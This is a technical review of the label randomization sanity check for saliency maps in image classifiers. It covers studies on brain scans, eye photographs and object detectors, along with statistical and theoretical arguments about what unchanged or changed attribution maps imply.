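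They list Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as failing "the sanity checks" without separating the two tests, and others have repeated the verdict for both tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) states that the two methods fail both checks. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) more precisely ties the failure of Guided Backpropagation to the parameter test.

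### Brain scans

Thomas and colleagues compared nine methods on three collections of fMRI scans. In the first, 58 people felt heat on the forearm or looked at a photograph of a former partner. In the second, 44 people moved their fingers, toes or tongue, and in the third, 44 people looked at bodies, faces, places or tools. A convolutional network predicted the person's task or mental state from a three-dimensional map of brain activity during one trial. The networks trained on true labels classified on average 89.3, 96.2 and 77.8 per cent of the test scans correctly, respectively. The networks trained on random labels only partly memorized them, and the movement network memorized the least.

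The comparison included three methods that the 2018 label experiments did not cover. DeepLift compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference input and passes the differences back to the input. DeepLift SHAP averages DeepLift maps over many reference inputs, in this case 50 scans drawn at random from the data. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer down to the input.

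Thomas and colleagues measured the mutual information between each method's maps from the true-label and random-label networks. In all three collections, the maps changed most for the gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLift SHAP. A method counted as sensitive to the labels if its mutual information was reliably lower than DeepLift's. This criterion is relative, so a method could meet it even if its maps from the two networks were quite similar.

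Four of the five lower-ranked methods (DeepLift, Integrated Gradients, LRP and gradient times input) multiply by the input or by its difference from a reference. This puts the same factor into both of the maps being compared, so the methods' low rank agrees with the 2018 results. The gradient's high rank does too. Only the EEG study found stable gradient maps after label randomization, and it may not have retrained its networks.

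The fifth lower-ranked method is SmoothGrad, whose maps had changed substantially in the 2018 test. It may have ranked lower here because Thomas and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the gradients. Absolute values from different noisy copies can't cancel the way signed gradients can, so the average shows how sensitive the output is to each point in the brain. Part of this sensitivity pattern comes from the network's architecture. In the movement network, the filters are three voxels (three-dimensional pixels) wide and move two voxels at a time, so some voxels fall under eight filter positions and others under one. The resulting grid is the same whatever the labels, and averaging over 50 noisy copies could make it stand out.

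The good result for DeepLift SHAP is harder to explain, since this method also multiplies by a difference from reference inputs. If the 50 references were drawn afresh for each map, chance differences between them would make the maps less similar even if the labels had no effect. But Thomas and colleagues report that maps generally varied little across their ten true-label networks, so chance is less likely to explain the whole result.

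### Photographs of the eye

Sigut and colleagues applied nine methods to 20 glaucoma networks, five for each of four architectures. They compared maps by region rather than pixel by pixel. In each map, they kept the pixels that scored more than 75 per cent of the maximum and calculated what share of them lay in each of seven regions, namely the background and six sectors of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. With 148 test images, this gave 1,036 numbers for each method and network. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the lists from the two networks being compared.

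Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Score-CAM, had high correlations after the networks were retrained on changed labels. Score-CAM hides parts of the image to find out how much each feature map of the last convolutional layer matters to the predicted class. For the ResNet50 and Xception architectures, the two methods' median correlations were close to or above 0.5, and Guided Backpropagation reached 0.75. Sigut and colleagues dropped both methods from the rest of the study.

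Both methods had passed the parameter test, in which no method's correlation was much above 0.25 in absolute value. Guided Backpropagation's results are the opposite of those from 2018, when random weights left its maps unchanged and random labels visibly changed them.

The correlations in the label test are difficult to interpret, partly because the networks may have kept some correct labels. A correlation can also be high because the maps generally mark some regions more than others, rather than because the maps for individual images are similar. For example, if every map had 70 per cent of its marked pixels in the background and 5 per cent in each sector, the correlation between any two networks would be 1, even if no two maps marked the same pixels within a region.

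The architecture also matters. When Sigut and colleagues compared true-label networks trained on different parts of the data, ResNet50 and Xception again gave the higher correlations, in some cases above 0.5. Maps from these architectures evidently tend to resemble each other even when the labels are unchanged. But the comparison excluded Guided Backpropagation and Score-CAM, which had been dropped earlier, so there is no control value for the two methods where one was most needed.

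The choice of class may have put Guided Backpropagation at a further disadvantage. Sigut and colleagues explained the class each network predicted, so the two maps must often have explained different classes. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly change with the class, which could account for part of its high correlation, rather than insensitivity to the training labels.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. Padmanabhan and colleagues examined three detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, but tested these only by randomizing their weights. For the label test, they retrained an SSD detector containing a VGG16 network on a simpler dataset of sonar images, which show marine debris such as chains and drink cartons. Training on COCO would have taken too long.

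The random-label detector was trained on random classes and on boxes with random noise added to their coordinates, until its mean average precision on the training set reached 80 per cent. This measure depends on finding objects, placing boxes accurately and assigning the right classes, so it isn't comparable with the 95 per cent accuracy threshold for classifiers. Because the boxes were also altered, a change in the maps can't be attributed to the class labels alone.

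Padmanabhan and colleagues compared the maps from Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each by eye, and concluded that none of the four methods failed the test. The true-label detector's maps had sharp features, while the random-label detector's maps looked smoother. The smoothed Integrated Gradients maps differed substantially for a chain, but for some other objects they differed only in texture and in the size of the scores.

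A difference in the size of the scores is weak evidence that a map depends on the labels. In the Integrated Gradients examples, the highest scores of the two detectors differ by a factor of more than ten trillion. One possible cause is an output probability very close to 0 or 1. The gradient of a softmax probability $P$ with respect to its own class score is $P(1-P)$, which is close to 0 in both cases. Two detectors could have very different scores just because one is more confident, even if they rank the pixels in the same order. Padmanabhan and colleagues used a similarity measure that would have shown such cases in the parameter test, but they don't report one for the label test.

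### Guided Backpropagation on digits and on brain scans

Sigut and colleagues rejected Guided Backpropagation, and Adebayo and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model or the labels. But Thomas and colleagues recommend it for relating brain activity to mental states when the network consists mainly of ReLUs.

The two groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the maps changed but were concerned that they still looked plausible, while Thomas and colleagues ranked the methods by how much their maps changed. Both observations can be true of the same maps, since a map can change more than DeepLift's and still mark most of a digit's strokes.

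The parameter test also gave opposite results for Guided Backpropagation. Random weights left its maps unchanged in 2018, but on fMRI the method was again among the most sensitive. This test uses no random labels, so differences in how the groups trained their random-label networks can't explain the conflict. The data, the architectures or the similarity measures are more likely causes.

Neither group tested these causes, but the way the method works suggests one. Let unit $k$ in the first layer have weights $w_k$ and bias $b_k$, a constant added to its input, so that it receives $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. Let $g_k$ be the signal that Guided Backpropagation passes down through this unit. The method blocks negative signals and inactive units, so $g_k$ is never negative, and it is zero unless $z_k$ is positive. The map is the sum of the vectors $g_k w_k$. Multiplying each pixel's score by the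 pixel's value and adding up gives

$$x \cdot E_{\text{GBP}} = \sum_k g_k\,(w_k \cdot x) = \sum_k g_k\,(z_k - b_k)$$

If the biases are zero, no term in this sum can be negative. On an MNIST image with black coded as zero, only the strokes contribute, so their average score, weighted by brightness, is positive or zero. This is true whatever labels the network learned from, and even if its weights are random. The ordinary gradient isn't constrained this way, because its backward signals can be negative. The calculation fits what Adebayo and colleagues saw in the digit maps. It also fits theoretical work they cite by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs its input under certain conditions.

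The same constraint may matter less for fMRI data. It fixes the sign of only one weighted sum, and a brain map has hundreds of thousands of voxels, compared with 784 pixels in a digit image, so the rest of the map can vary more. Brain activity maps also contain negative values, so a positive sum doesn't require positive scores in any particular region. The fMRI networks also used batch normalization, which shifts the input of each ReLU and acts like a bias. If the shifts are large, the sum can be negative. Depth is less likely to explain the difference, since the 2018 convolutional network had three layers of ReLUs and the fMRI networks had three or four.

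If Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs its input, that would also weaken the evidence for recommending it. Thomas and colleagues favour the method partly because its maps agreed best with a standard statistical analysis of the brain scans. They put the attribution maps through nearly the same analysis before comparing the two, so a method that copied each scan into its map would score extremely well. Copying alone can't explain the fMRI results, because copied maps would not have changed when the labels were randomized. To separate the possible causes, researchers could apply both groups' similarity measures to digits and brain scans, with seed controls for each.

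### Checks by the developers of new methods

Developers have also used the test to support their own methods. Gupta and Arora wanted to remove the image outline that gradient times input leaves behind. Their method, Competitive Gradient times Input, computes a map for every class. It keeps a pixel's positive score for the chosen class only if no other class gives that pixel a higher score, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. It sets all other pixels to zero. In their test with permuted MNIST labels, this removed the digit 3 that remains visible in the ordinary gradient times input map.

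To see why, suppose the scores that $k$ classes give a pixel are independent random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative. The chosen class has the highest score with probability $1/k$ and the lowest with the same probability, so about $2/k$ of the nonzero pixels survive, or a fifth for ten classes. Gupta and Arora give $1/k$, which leaves out the negative scores.

Now take an image in which 20 per cent of the pixels are nonzero. Without competition, the maps from two unrelated networks mark exactly the same pixels. With competition, each map marks about 4 per cent of the image and the two share 0.8 per cent. The correlation between the two sets of marked pixels falls from 1 to

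$$\frac{0.008 - 0.04^2}{0.04 \times 0.96} \approx 0.17$$

Competition thus removes most of the similarity that comes from the image alone, but it needs several classes to work. In a two-class network with opposite scores, the chosen class has either the higher, positive score or the lower, negative one at every pixel, so competition removes nothing. It would not help in a task such as diagnosing glaucoma if the network's scores were opposite in this way.

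*GAM* (Barkan, Caciularu and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gradient Activation Maps, which multiply the positive part of each feature map by the positive part of its gradient, position by position, and combine the results from several layers. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* extends Integrated Gradients by also averaging over changes to the network's internal layers. Mehdi and Tiwary developed TERP, which hides random patches of an image, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model with as few patches as possible. All three papers report that their method passed the test.

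| Method | Network and data | Evidence | Reported result with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive Gradient times Input | AlexNet, MNIST | One image of a 3 | The digit disappears |
| Gradient Activation Maps | LeNet-5, MNIST | One image of a 1 | The map no longer marks the digit properly |
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | VGG-19, ImageNet | 50,000 pairs of maps | Very low Spearman correlations |
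| TERP | Vision transformer, photographs of faces | One face with glasses | The explanation changes |

The test of Iterated Integrated Attributions is the only one of the four that measures similarity over many images, and the only one that uses natural photographs of many kinds of object, which the 2018 label experiments left out. The random-label VGG-19 reached more than 95 per cent training accuracy, so it apparently memorized over a million labels. But the test includes no other attribution method and no seed control, so any two VGG-19 networks might show similarly low correlations.

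Single images are even weaker evidence, especially when an explanation marks very little. TERP divided the face into 196 patches and explained the original prediction of "Eyeglasses" with three of them. Two sets of three patches chosen at random have no patch in common about 95 per cent of the time, so an arbitrary method would usually produce a changed explanation too. Running TERP on a second network trained on the true labels would show whether it selects the same patches when the labels stay the same.

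### Recent use of the parameter test alone

Several papers from 2026 check attribution methods by randomizing weights, without retraining on permuted labels. *Hidden Monotonicity* randomizes the weights in the last three feed-forward layers of a VGG16 network, and *Playing the Network Backward* randomizes all the layers. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* combines random weights with shuffled input pixels.

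*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, compares maps for 40 apple images before and after randomizing the network's weights. The average Spearman correlation was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad when only the classifier was randomized, and 0.18 and 0.26 when the whole network was. These results show how much the maps depend on the weights in different layers, but not whether training on other labels would have changed them.

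Training time may be one reason for the preference. Researchers can randomize a published network almost immediately, while the label test requires them to train another network until it memorizes the randomized labels, and seed controls require more training runs. Padmanabhan and colleagues gave training time as their reason for leaving the COCO detectors out of the label test.

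## What unchanged maps imply

Suppose that permuting the labels leaves a method's maps as they were. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the method "cannot possibly explain" anything that depends on the relationship between images and labels. Written out, their argument has three premises:

1. The true-label and random-label networks embody different relationships between inputs and labels.
2. An explanation of a relationship must differ when the relationship does.
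3. The method's maps do not differ between the two networks.

It follows that the maps do not explain the relationship between inputs and labels. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise.

Later summaries often claim more. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, an attribution that doesn't change is "not sensitive to what the model has learned". *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, expects a strong method to give dissimilar maps for the two networks, because only the true-label network's maps reflect meaningful features. But a map of the random-label network should show what that network used to memorize its labels, even if those features are meaningless. A method could therefore describe both networks correctly and still give similar maps.

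### Telling the networks apart by their maps

The argument is strongest as a claim about what a reader can find out from the maps, because this version doesn't depend on what a correct map would look like. Take one image and one attribution method. Let $P$ be the distribution of the image's map over true-label networks with different random starting weights, and $Q$ the same for networks trained on one set of permuted labels. The total variation distance between the two is

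$$\delta = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

where $A$ can be any set of maps, such as all those with their highest score inside the lung. The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap.

Now suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a map from $P$ for heads or from $Q$ for tails. A reader who answers "true labels" whenever the map belongs to $A$ has an accuracy of

$$\tfrac12 P(A) + \tfrac12\big(1 - Q(A)\big) = \tfrac12\big(1 + P(A) - Q(A)\big) \le \frac{1+\delta}{2}$$

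and the best choice of $A$ reaches this limit. The result is known as Le Cam's lemma, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 27* prove it for the error rate, $(1-\delta)/2$. If $\delta$ is 0, the reader does no better than the coin. If it is 0.1, the best possible accuracy is 55 per cent.

$\delta$ limits every conclusion a doctor can draw from the map, even when the doctor knows that nobody shuffled the diagnoses. Suppose a doctor looks at one scan's maps from many true-label networks and concludes for 80 per cent of them that the network recognized a tumour by its outline. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the doctor would conclude the same for at least 70 per cent of the networks that memorized random diagnoses. If $\delta$ is 0, the two rates are equal, and the map is no evidence that the network learned anything about tumours from its labels.

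Several maps can reveal more than a single map. If 101 independent maps each show a pattern with a probability of 55 per cent for one kind of network and 45 per cent for the other, a majority vote identifies the kind of network correctly about 84 per cent of the time. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports a similar rise for a different problem, in which a trained program had to detect a fault involving missing values in a classifier's data. The program's accuracy rose from 63.2 per cent with one SHAP explanation to 84.0 per cent with 10 and 99.8 per cent with 100. More maps are useless only if the whole collection has the same joint distribution for both kinds of network.

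People may learn less from the maps than the limit allows. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network, and they were right 52 per cent of the time. If they had read the maps perfectly, that accuracy would imply a $\delta$ of only 0.04, but they probably did not.

### Establishing that the maps do not differ

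The distributions $P$ and $Q$ cover many retrained networks, so comparing two networks can't replace comparing $P$ and $Q$. An accuracy of $a$ in the guessing game implies that $\delta$ is at least $2a - 1$. For two MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, Watson and colleagues' classifier identified which network a map came from with at least 97.3 per cent accuracy, so the distance between the networks' maps was at least 0.946.

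A classifier trained on the maps of some networks and tested on the maps of others can still help. This is a form of two-sample test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) covers the general approach. High accuracy would show that the labels affect the maps, but low accuracy would be less conclusive because a better classifier might succeed.

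The similarities from a complete label randomization test offer a simpler check. Let $s_{TT}$ be the average similarity between maps from two true-label networks, $s_{RR}$ between maps from two random-label networks, and $s_{TR}$ between maps from one of each. They combine into

$$D^2 = s_{TT} + s_{RR} - 2\,s_{TR}$$

which has the form of the maximum mean discrepancy, another distance in the Carnegie Mellon University notes. If the similarity is a correlation, $D^2$ is the squared distance between the average true-label map and the average random-label map, once each map has been standardized. For the invented methods A to D in the earlier table, it would be 0.03, 0.02, 1.05 and 0.55. Methods A and B get almost the same value even though A's maps are very stable and B's hardly repeat at all.

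A $D^2$ of zero implies less than a $\delta$ of zero. It means the average maps agree, but individual maps could still vary more with one set of labels than with the other. A high similarity between maps from one true-label network and one random-label network implies even less, and most published results are of this kind.

### Features that help with both tasks

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues questioned whether the maps have to differ at all. The reviewer wrote that randomizing the labels forces the network to memorize images, and that the features that help to classify an image might also help to memorize it. The reviewer agreed that "one would hope to see a difference". After the authors replied, the reviewer raised the paper's rating to 8 but was "still missing a thorough discussion of the label permutation test".

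The objection matters for handwritten digits because, on a black background, only the strokes distinguish one image from another. A network that recognizes a 3 and a network that has memorized the label 7 for that particular image both have to rely on the strokes. If a map only shows where the useful information is, marking the strokes is correct for both networks. Networks do learn features of the images from random labels, so the two networks may have more in common than the pixels they use.

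Still, two networks can use the same strokes differently. A 3 differs from an 8 by the gaps on its left side, and ink in those gaps should lower a good classifier's score for 3. The gradient can show this because it can be negative at a black pixel. A network that memorized the image need not treat the gaps this way. Methods that multiply by the input can't show the difference, since they give every black pixel an attribution of zero. The same reviewer considered this special treatment of zero the main reason to avoid them.

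The objection therefore concerns whether the method is at fault when a map doesn't change. If both networks really use the same pixels, a map of those pixels is accurate, but their location alone can't answer the reader's question. The limit set by $\delta$ applies either way, so a reader who sees only marked strokes can't tell whether the network recognizes the image or has memorized its label.

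*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls a result a "dead salmon" if an analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The term refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found responses to them. A random-label network fits this description only in part, because it has no mechanism for recognizing digits but does have one for producing the memorized labels. A map that marks a digit's strokes may describe that mechanism correctly. A reader makes a false discovery by taking the marked strokes as evidence that the network recognizes digits.

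### Yona and Greenfeld's redesigned tasks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, develop a similar objection to the model parameter randomization test. An untrained network may already represent a digit well enough for its map to highlight the digit, as the trained network's map should. Similar maps would then not be evidence for or against the attribution method. Yona and Greenfeld did not rerun the label randomization test. They mention it in a footnote, where they say they focus on randomized weights.

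They express the objection as a causal question: how much does training the network change the map of image $x$? Their answer averages over the tasks $t$ that the image could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $E(x; M_t)$ is the map from a network trained on task $t$, and $E(x; M')$ is the map from an untrained one. Adebayo and colleagues considered only natural tasks, such as naming the digit in an MNIST image. Yona and Greenfeld argue that the task confounds the comparison, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the maps explain. "Confounds" is not quite the right word, because the task changes the size of the effect but does not affect whether the researcher uses a trained or an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld's practical point still holds, because a result from one task may not carry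 over to another.

They designed three tasks in which a trained network should look at something that an untrained network would not single out:

| Images | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, half of them with the bottom half deleted | Tell damaged digits from intact ones | Guided Backpropagation maps of intact digits differ clearly between the trained and untrained networks |
| MNIST digits with an added rectangle, an added circle or no addition | One network identifies the addition, another the digit | Both methods mark the object that each network needs |
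| Two small ImageNet photographs, one from each of two groups of classes | Name the object from the first group | Both methods mark only the relevant photograph |

"Both methods" refers to Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient. In the third task, a random network and a pretrained network without fine-tuning gave positive scores to both photographs. The fine-tuned network reached about 77 per cent test accuracy, and the two networks in the second task reached 99 per cent. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye.

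The second task comes closest to label randomization, because two networks learn different labels for the same kind of image. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed with the labels, so the method can be sensitive to them, but neither set of labels was random. Permuting the labels of these images would make a useful test. A network that identifies the added shape should ignore the digit, whereas one that memorizes random labels could use both the shape and the digit. Correct maps for the two networks should therefore differ in location, not just in sign.

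Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, takes Yona and Greenfeld's work to mean that a failed parameter test doesn't show general insensitivity to weights. The network's built-in tendencies may be strong enough to produce plausible maps for certain combinations of method and task. The same caution applies to the label test, so unchanged maps on MNIST are a finding about the combination of method, architecture and dataset. Adebayo and colleagues call their paper a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

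This limits how far a failure generalizes, but it doesn't help someone whose method failed on their own task. A doctor who needs maps that depend on the diagnoses in scans can't use maps that depend on added rectangles instead. Yona and Greenfeld also accept that maps for debugging must depend on the model. They worry that this requirement may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tested met it once the task was suitable.

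### Agreement at a single image

A saliency map describes a network's behaviour for one input, and two functions can agree at that input without agreeing elsewhere. Take $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and $g(x) = x_1 x_2$. At $(1, 1)$, both have the gradient $(1, 1)$. At $(3, 1)$, the gradient of $f$ is still $(1, 1)$, but the gradient of $g$ is $(1, 3)$. The identical maps at $(1, 1)$ are both correct, even though the functions differ.

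Testing many images makes such a coincidence less likely, and for the gradient there is a limit to how far the agreement can go. Consider a training image $x_a$ from class $a$ that the permutation labelled $b$, and an image $x_b$ from class $b$ that it labelled $a$. Let $d = S_a - S_b$ be the difference between the two class scores in the true-label network, and $d'$ the same difference in the random-label network. If both networks fit their labels,

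$$d(x_a) > 0 > d(x_b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad d'(x_a) < 0 < d'(x_b)$$

If the networks had the same gradient maps for both classes at every input, $d'$ could differ from $d$ only by a constant. Adding a constant can't reverse the order of two numbers, but here the order is reversed, so the gradients must differ somewhere between the two images. They don't have to differ at either image, so a test on any finite set of images could miss the change.

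Integrated Gradients maps can stay unchanged in fewer cases. By completeness, the scores for class $a$ minus the scores for class $b$ add up to $d(x) - d(\bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the baseline. If both networks gave identical maps for both classes at $x_a$ and $x_b$, $d$ and $d'$ would again differ only by a constant at these images, which is impossible. At least one of the four maps therefore has to change. If a researcher finds no change in any of them, scaling the maps, removing their signs or calculating their similarity must have hidden it.

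Completeness guarantees that some total changes, but not that each feature's score reflects its role. For a single feature with baseline 0 and value 1, Integrated Gradients gives the score $f(1) - f(0)$. That score is 1 both for a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 and for one that rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. If both trends continue, increasing the feature slightly raises the first function and lowers the second.

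Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their result covers methods that are complete and linear, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear means here that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. For any score and almost any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both. Suppose a reader uses a feature's score to decide between two kinds of behaviour. Let sensitivity be the lowest rate of correct answers over all models with the first kind, and specificity the lowest rate over all models with the second. Then

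$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than guessing. This is a worst case over all models in the class, whereas $\delta$ concerns the networks that training actually produces.

An unchanged score means different things for different methods. With Integrated Gradients or SHAP, the feature's local role may have changed completely. With the plain gradient, an unchanged score means that both networks respond the same way to a small enough change in that pixel, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for such changes.

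### Label changes that should leave the maps alone

Some invariances to the labels are correct. Suppose a hospital renames all its diagnoses, so that class $c$ becomes class $\pi(c)$ in every record. Every label may have changed, but the same scans still belong together. The original network can serve the new labels if its outputs are put in a different order:

$$S'_{\pi(c)}(x) = S_c(x)$$

If the classes are only renamed, the map for a renamed class should be identical to the map for the original one. A method whose maps changed would be responding to the class names. Permuting the labels among the scans is different because it breaks up the groups of scans that shared a label.

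After a renaming, the researcher has to compare the outputs for the same group of scans rather than the same name. Otherwise, swapping two names could look like a drastic change even though the network distinguishes the scans exactly as before.

Some changes to the weights should leave the map unchanged. For example, doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU and halving its outgoing weights does not change the function the network computes, so its gradient map must stay the same. An explanation should therefore be required to change with the relationship between inputs and labels only when the change matters to the reader's task, as Adebayo and colleagues recognize.

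### Patterns that come from the architecture

Maps can also stay the same because they reflect the architecture, which both networks share. Adebayo and colleagues accept that such maps may contain information about the assumptions built into a network. They recommend using these maps only where knowing the architecture is enough for a useful explanation.

Their example is a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter across the image, passes each response through a ReLU and adds up the results. Let $w_{pq}$ be the filter's weights, with $p$ and $q$ each running from −1 to 1, and let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is then

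$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p,\,q} w_{pq}\, a_{i+p,\,j+q}$$

In a uniform area, all neighbouring units are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, some units are active and others are not, and the gradient changes.

A one-dimensional version shows what happens when training changes the filter. Let the image be a row of eight pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and count a ReLU as active only if its input is positive:

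| Filter | Gradient map |
|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| (−1, 2, −1) | 0, 0, 0, −1, 2, −1, 0, 0 |

The filters respond to different patterns, and both maps are exactly right, yet both mark only the pixels around the edge. The reviewer who raised the point about memorization also objected that a one-layer convolutional network is essentially a pooled edge detector, so edges in its map need not mean that the method has failed. Another reviewer asked for "model parameters" instead of "properties of the model", since the architecture is also a property.

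Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make a related argument about layers that stay the same in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. If a network's early layers don't respond to a pixel, the later layers can't either, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low score however those later layers change. They randomized a VGG16 network above its twelfth layer and compared LRP maps before and after. Areas such as a lake's surface and a stretch of grass remained irrelevant.

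Binder and colleagues' argument concerns the parameter test, where the lower layers keep their trained weights. It also applies to the label test if both networks share frozen pretrained layers, as some fine-tuned medical classifiers would. It is weaker for networks trained from scratch, because their early layers typically have similar statistics but different filters. Binder and colleagues do not dispute that a good method should be sensitive to a model's parameters.

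A shared architecture can explain why correct maps look alike, but the maps still aren't evidence about the labels. If the same edges would appear in a map whatever the network had learned, a reader can't use them to find out what it learned.

### Uses that remain

If a method's maps have the same distribution under true and random labels, they can't reveal what a network has learned about the relationship between inputs and labels, including spurious relationships. Suppose most scans of diseased patients come from one hospital, which places a metal marker in the corner of each scan. A network trained on the true diagnoses may learn to treat the marker as a sign of disease. Permuting the diagnoses breaks the link between marker and disease. If the maps look the same either way, a highlighted marker is no evidence that the network associates it with disease. This conclusion applies only to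 the data and architecture tested, and tests with planted features check more directly whether a method can reveal such relationships.

It is also doubtful that these maps can reveal mislabelled training examples. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after flipping 10 per cent of the labels. They compared its maps of the mislabelled images with maps of the same images from a network that had learned the correct labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods tested. However, the first network fitted only 93.2 per cent of its training labels, so it may have learned as few as a third of the wrong ones. For images whose wrong labels it had not learned, a similar map could be correct. In the paper's study with 54 participants, people who saw the network trained on mislabelled images rejected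 it mainly because of its predictions rather than its maps.

Unchanged maps may still show which parts of an image affect the output. Hiding a digit's strokes would probably change the prediction of both a network that recognized the digit and one that had memorized the image, so the same map could be useful for both. Binder and colleagues replaced parts of ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in this comparison, although it did poorly in the parameter test. They did not run the comparison on random-label networks.

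Other uses of saliency maps don't require an explanation of the network. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that some saliency methods work much like image processing without labels, such as edge detection, segmentation or denoising. They also mention a system that uses Guided Backpropagation as one step in finding shadows in ultrasound images. Its developers can check whether it finds the shadows, so for this purpose it doesn't matter whether the maps would look the same after training on shuffled labels.

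## What changed maps imply

A method passes the label randomization test if its maps change substantially once the network has memorized permuted labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls passing the test "necessary" for an explanation but "not sufficient", because a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task. A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues had already written that the tests "can't identify really good explanations, only bad ones".

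Passing the label randomization test is necessary only for uses that depend on the labels. There is no agreed threshold for what counts as a substantial change. The survey's table marks gradient times input and Integrated Gradients as passing the test and Guided Backpropagation as failing it, citing the 2018 paper for all three. But that paper describes much the same result for each method, with the map changing and most of the digit remaining visible.

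### A method that outputs noise

It is easy to build a method that passes and explains nothing. Let $\theta$ be the list of all weights in a trained network. A hash function $h$ turns such a list into a single key, and changing any weight produces an unrelated key. A random number generator $G$ starts from the key and draws one normally distributed number for each pixel:

$$E_{\text{noise}}(x) = G(h(\theta))$$

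The method never uses the image $x$. It looks repeatable because the same network always gets the same map. Retraining on permuted labels changes the weights and therefore the whole map. For MNIST images, the correlation between the old and new maps averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{784}$, or about 0.04, whether or not the maps keep their signs. The method also passes the model parameter randomization test.

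A seed control reveals this method's flaw, because two networks trained on the true labels with different seeds also get unrelated maps. All three similarities in the formula for $D^2$ are about zero, and so is $D^2$. The maps have the same distribution over many retrained networks whatever the labels were, so $\delta$ is zero too. A pass without a seed control therefore doesn't even show that the maps contain information about the labels.

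A small change gets the noise past the seed control. Choose ten easy test digits, one from each class, that every true-label network classifies correctly. Then compute the key from the image and the network's ten predictions instead of its weights:

$$E'_{\text{noise}}(x) = G(h(x, \text{predictions}))$$

All true-label networks now produce the same map of a given image. Random-label networks perform at chance on unseen digits, so two of them make the same ten predictions only about once in ten billion cases, and their maps are unrelated. This gives $s_{TT} = 1$, $s_{TR} = s_{RR} = 0$ and $D^2 = 1$. The maps distinguish the two kinds of network almost perfectly, but no pixel's score describes that pixel's effect. Even a complete label randomization test therefore can't establish that individual scores are correct.

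Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested pure noise on a related problem. They simulated ideal maps and noise maps for networks that did or did not rely on a planted stripe, and trained a classifier to tell from a map which kind of network it came from. The classifier was right 82.3 per cent of the time with ideal maps and 51.2 per cent with noise, which is about chance. On images without the stripe, the average SSIM between maps for the two kinds of network was nearly the same for the ideal method (0.991) as for noise (0.996), probably because the constants in SSIM dominate when most values in a map are small.

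### Other reasons for a change

With real attribution methods, several things can change a map besides what the network learned from its labels:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Retraining on the same labels changes the map as much | Add a seed control |
| Scale | One map is ten times the other, and their SSIM can be as low as 0.04 | Scale both maps the same way or compare ranks |
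| Sign | One map is the negative of the other, and their signed correlation is −1 | Compare absolute values as well |
| Confidence | One network gives more extreme probabilities | Explain class scores instead of probabilities |

Confidence can alter the pattern of a map as well as its size. The gradient of a class probability is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

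which is a weighted sum of contrasts between class $c$ and its rivals. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the runner-up gets 2.7 times the weight of the third class. A network with exactly double these scores makes the same predictions with more confidence, and the ratio rises to 7.4. The map shifts towards the contrast with the runner-up, and scaling does not undo the shift. A gradient map of the class score would only double.

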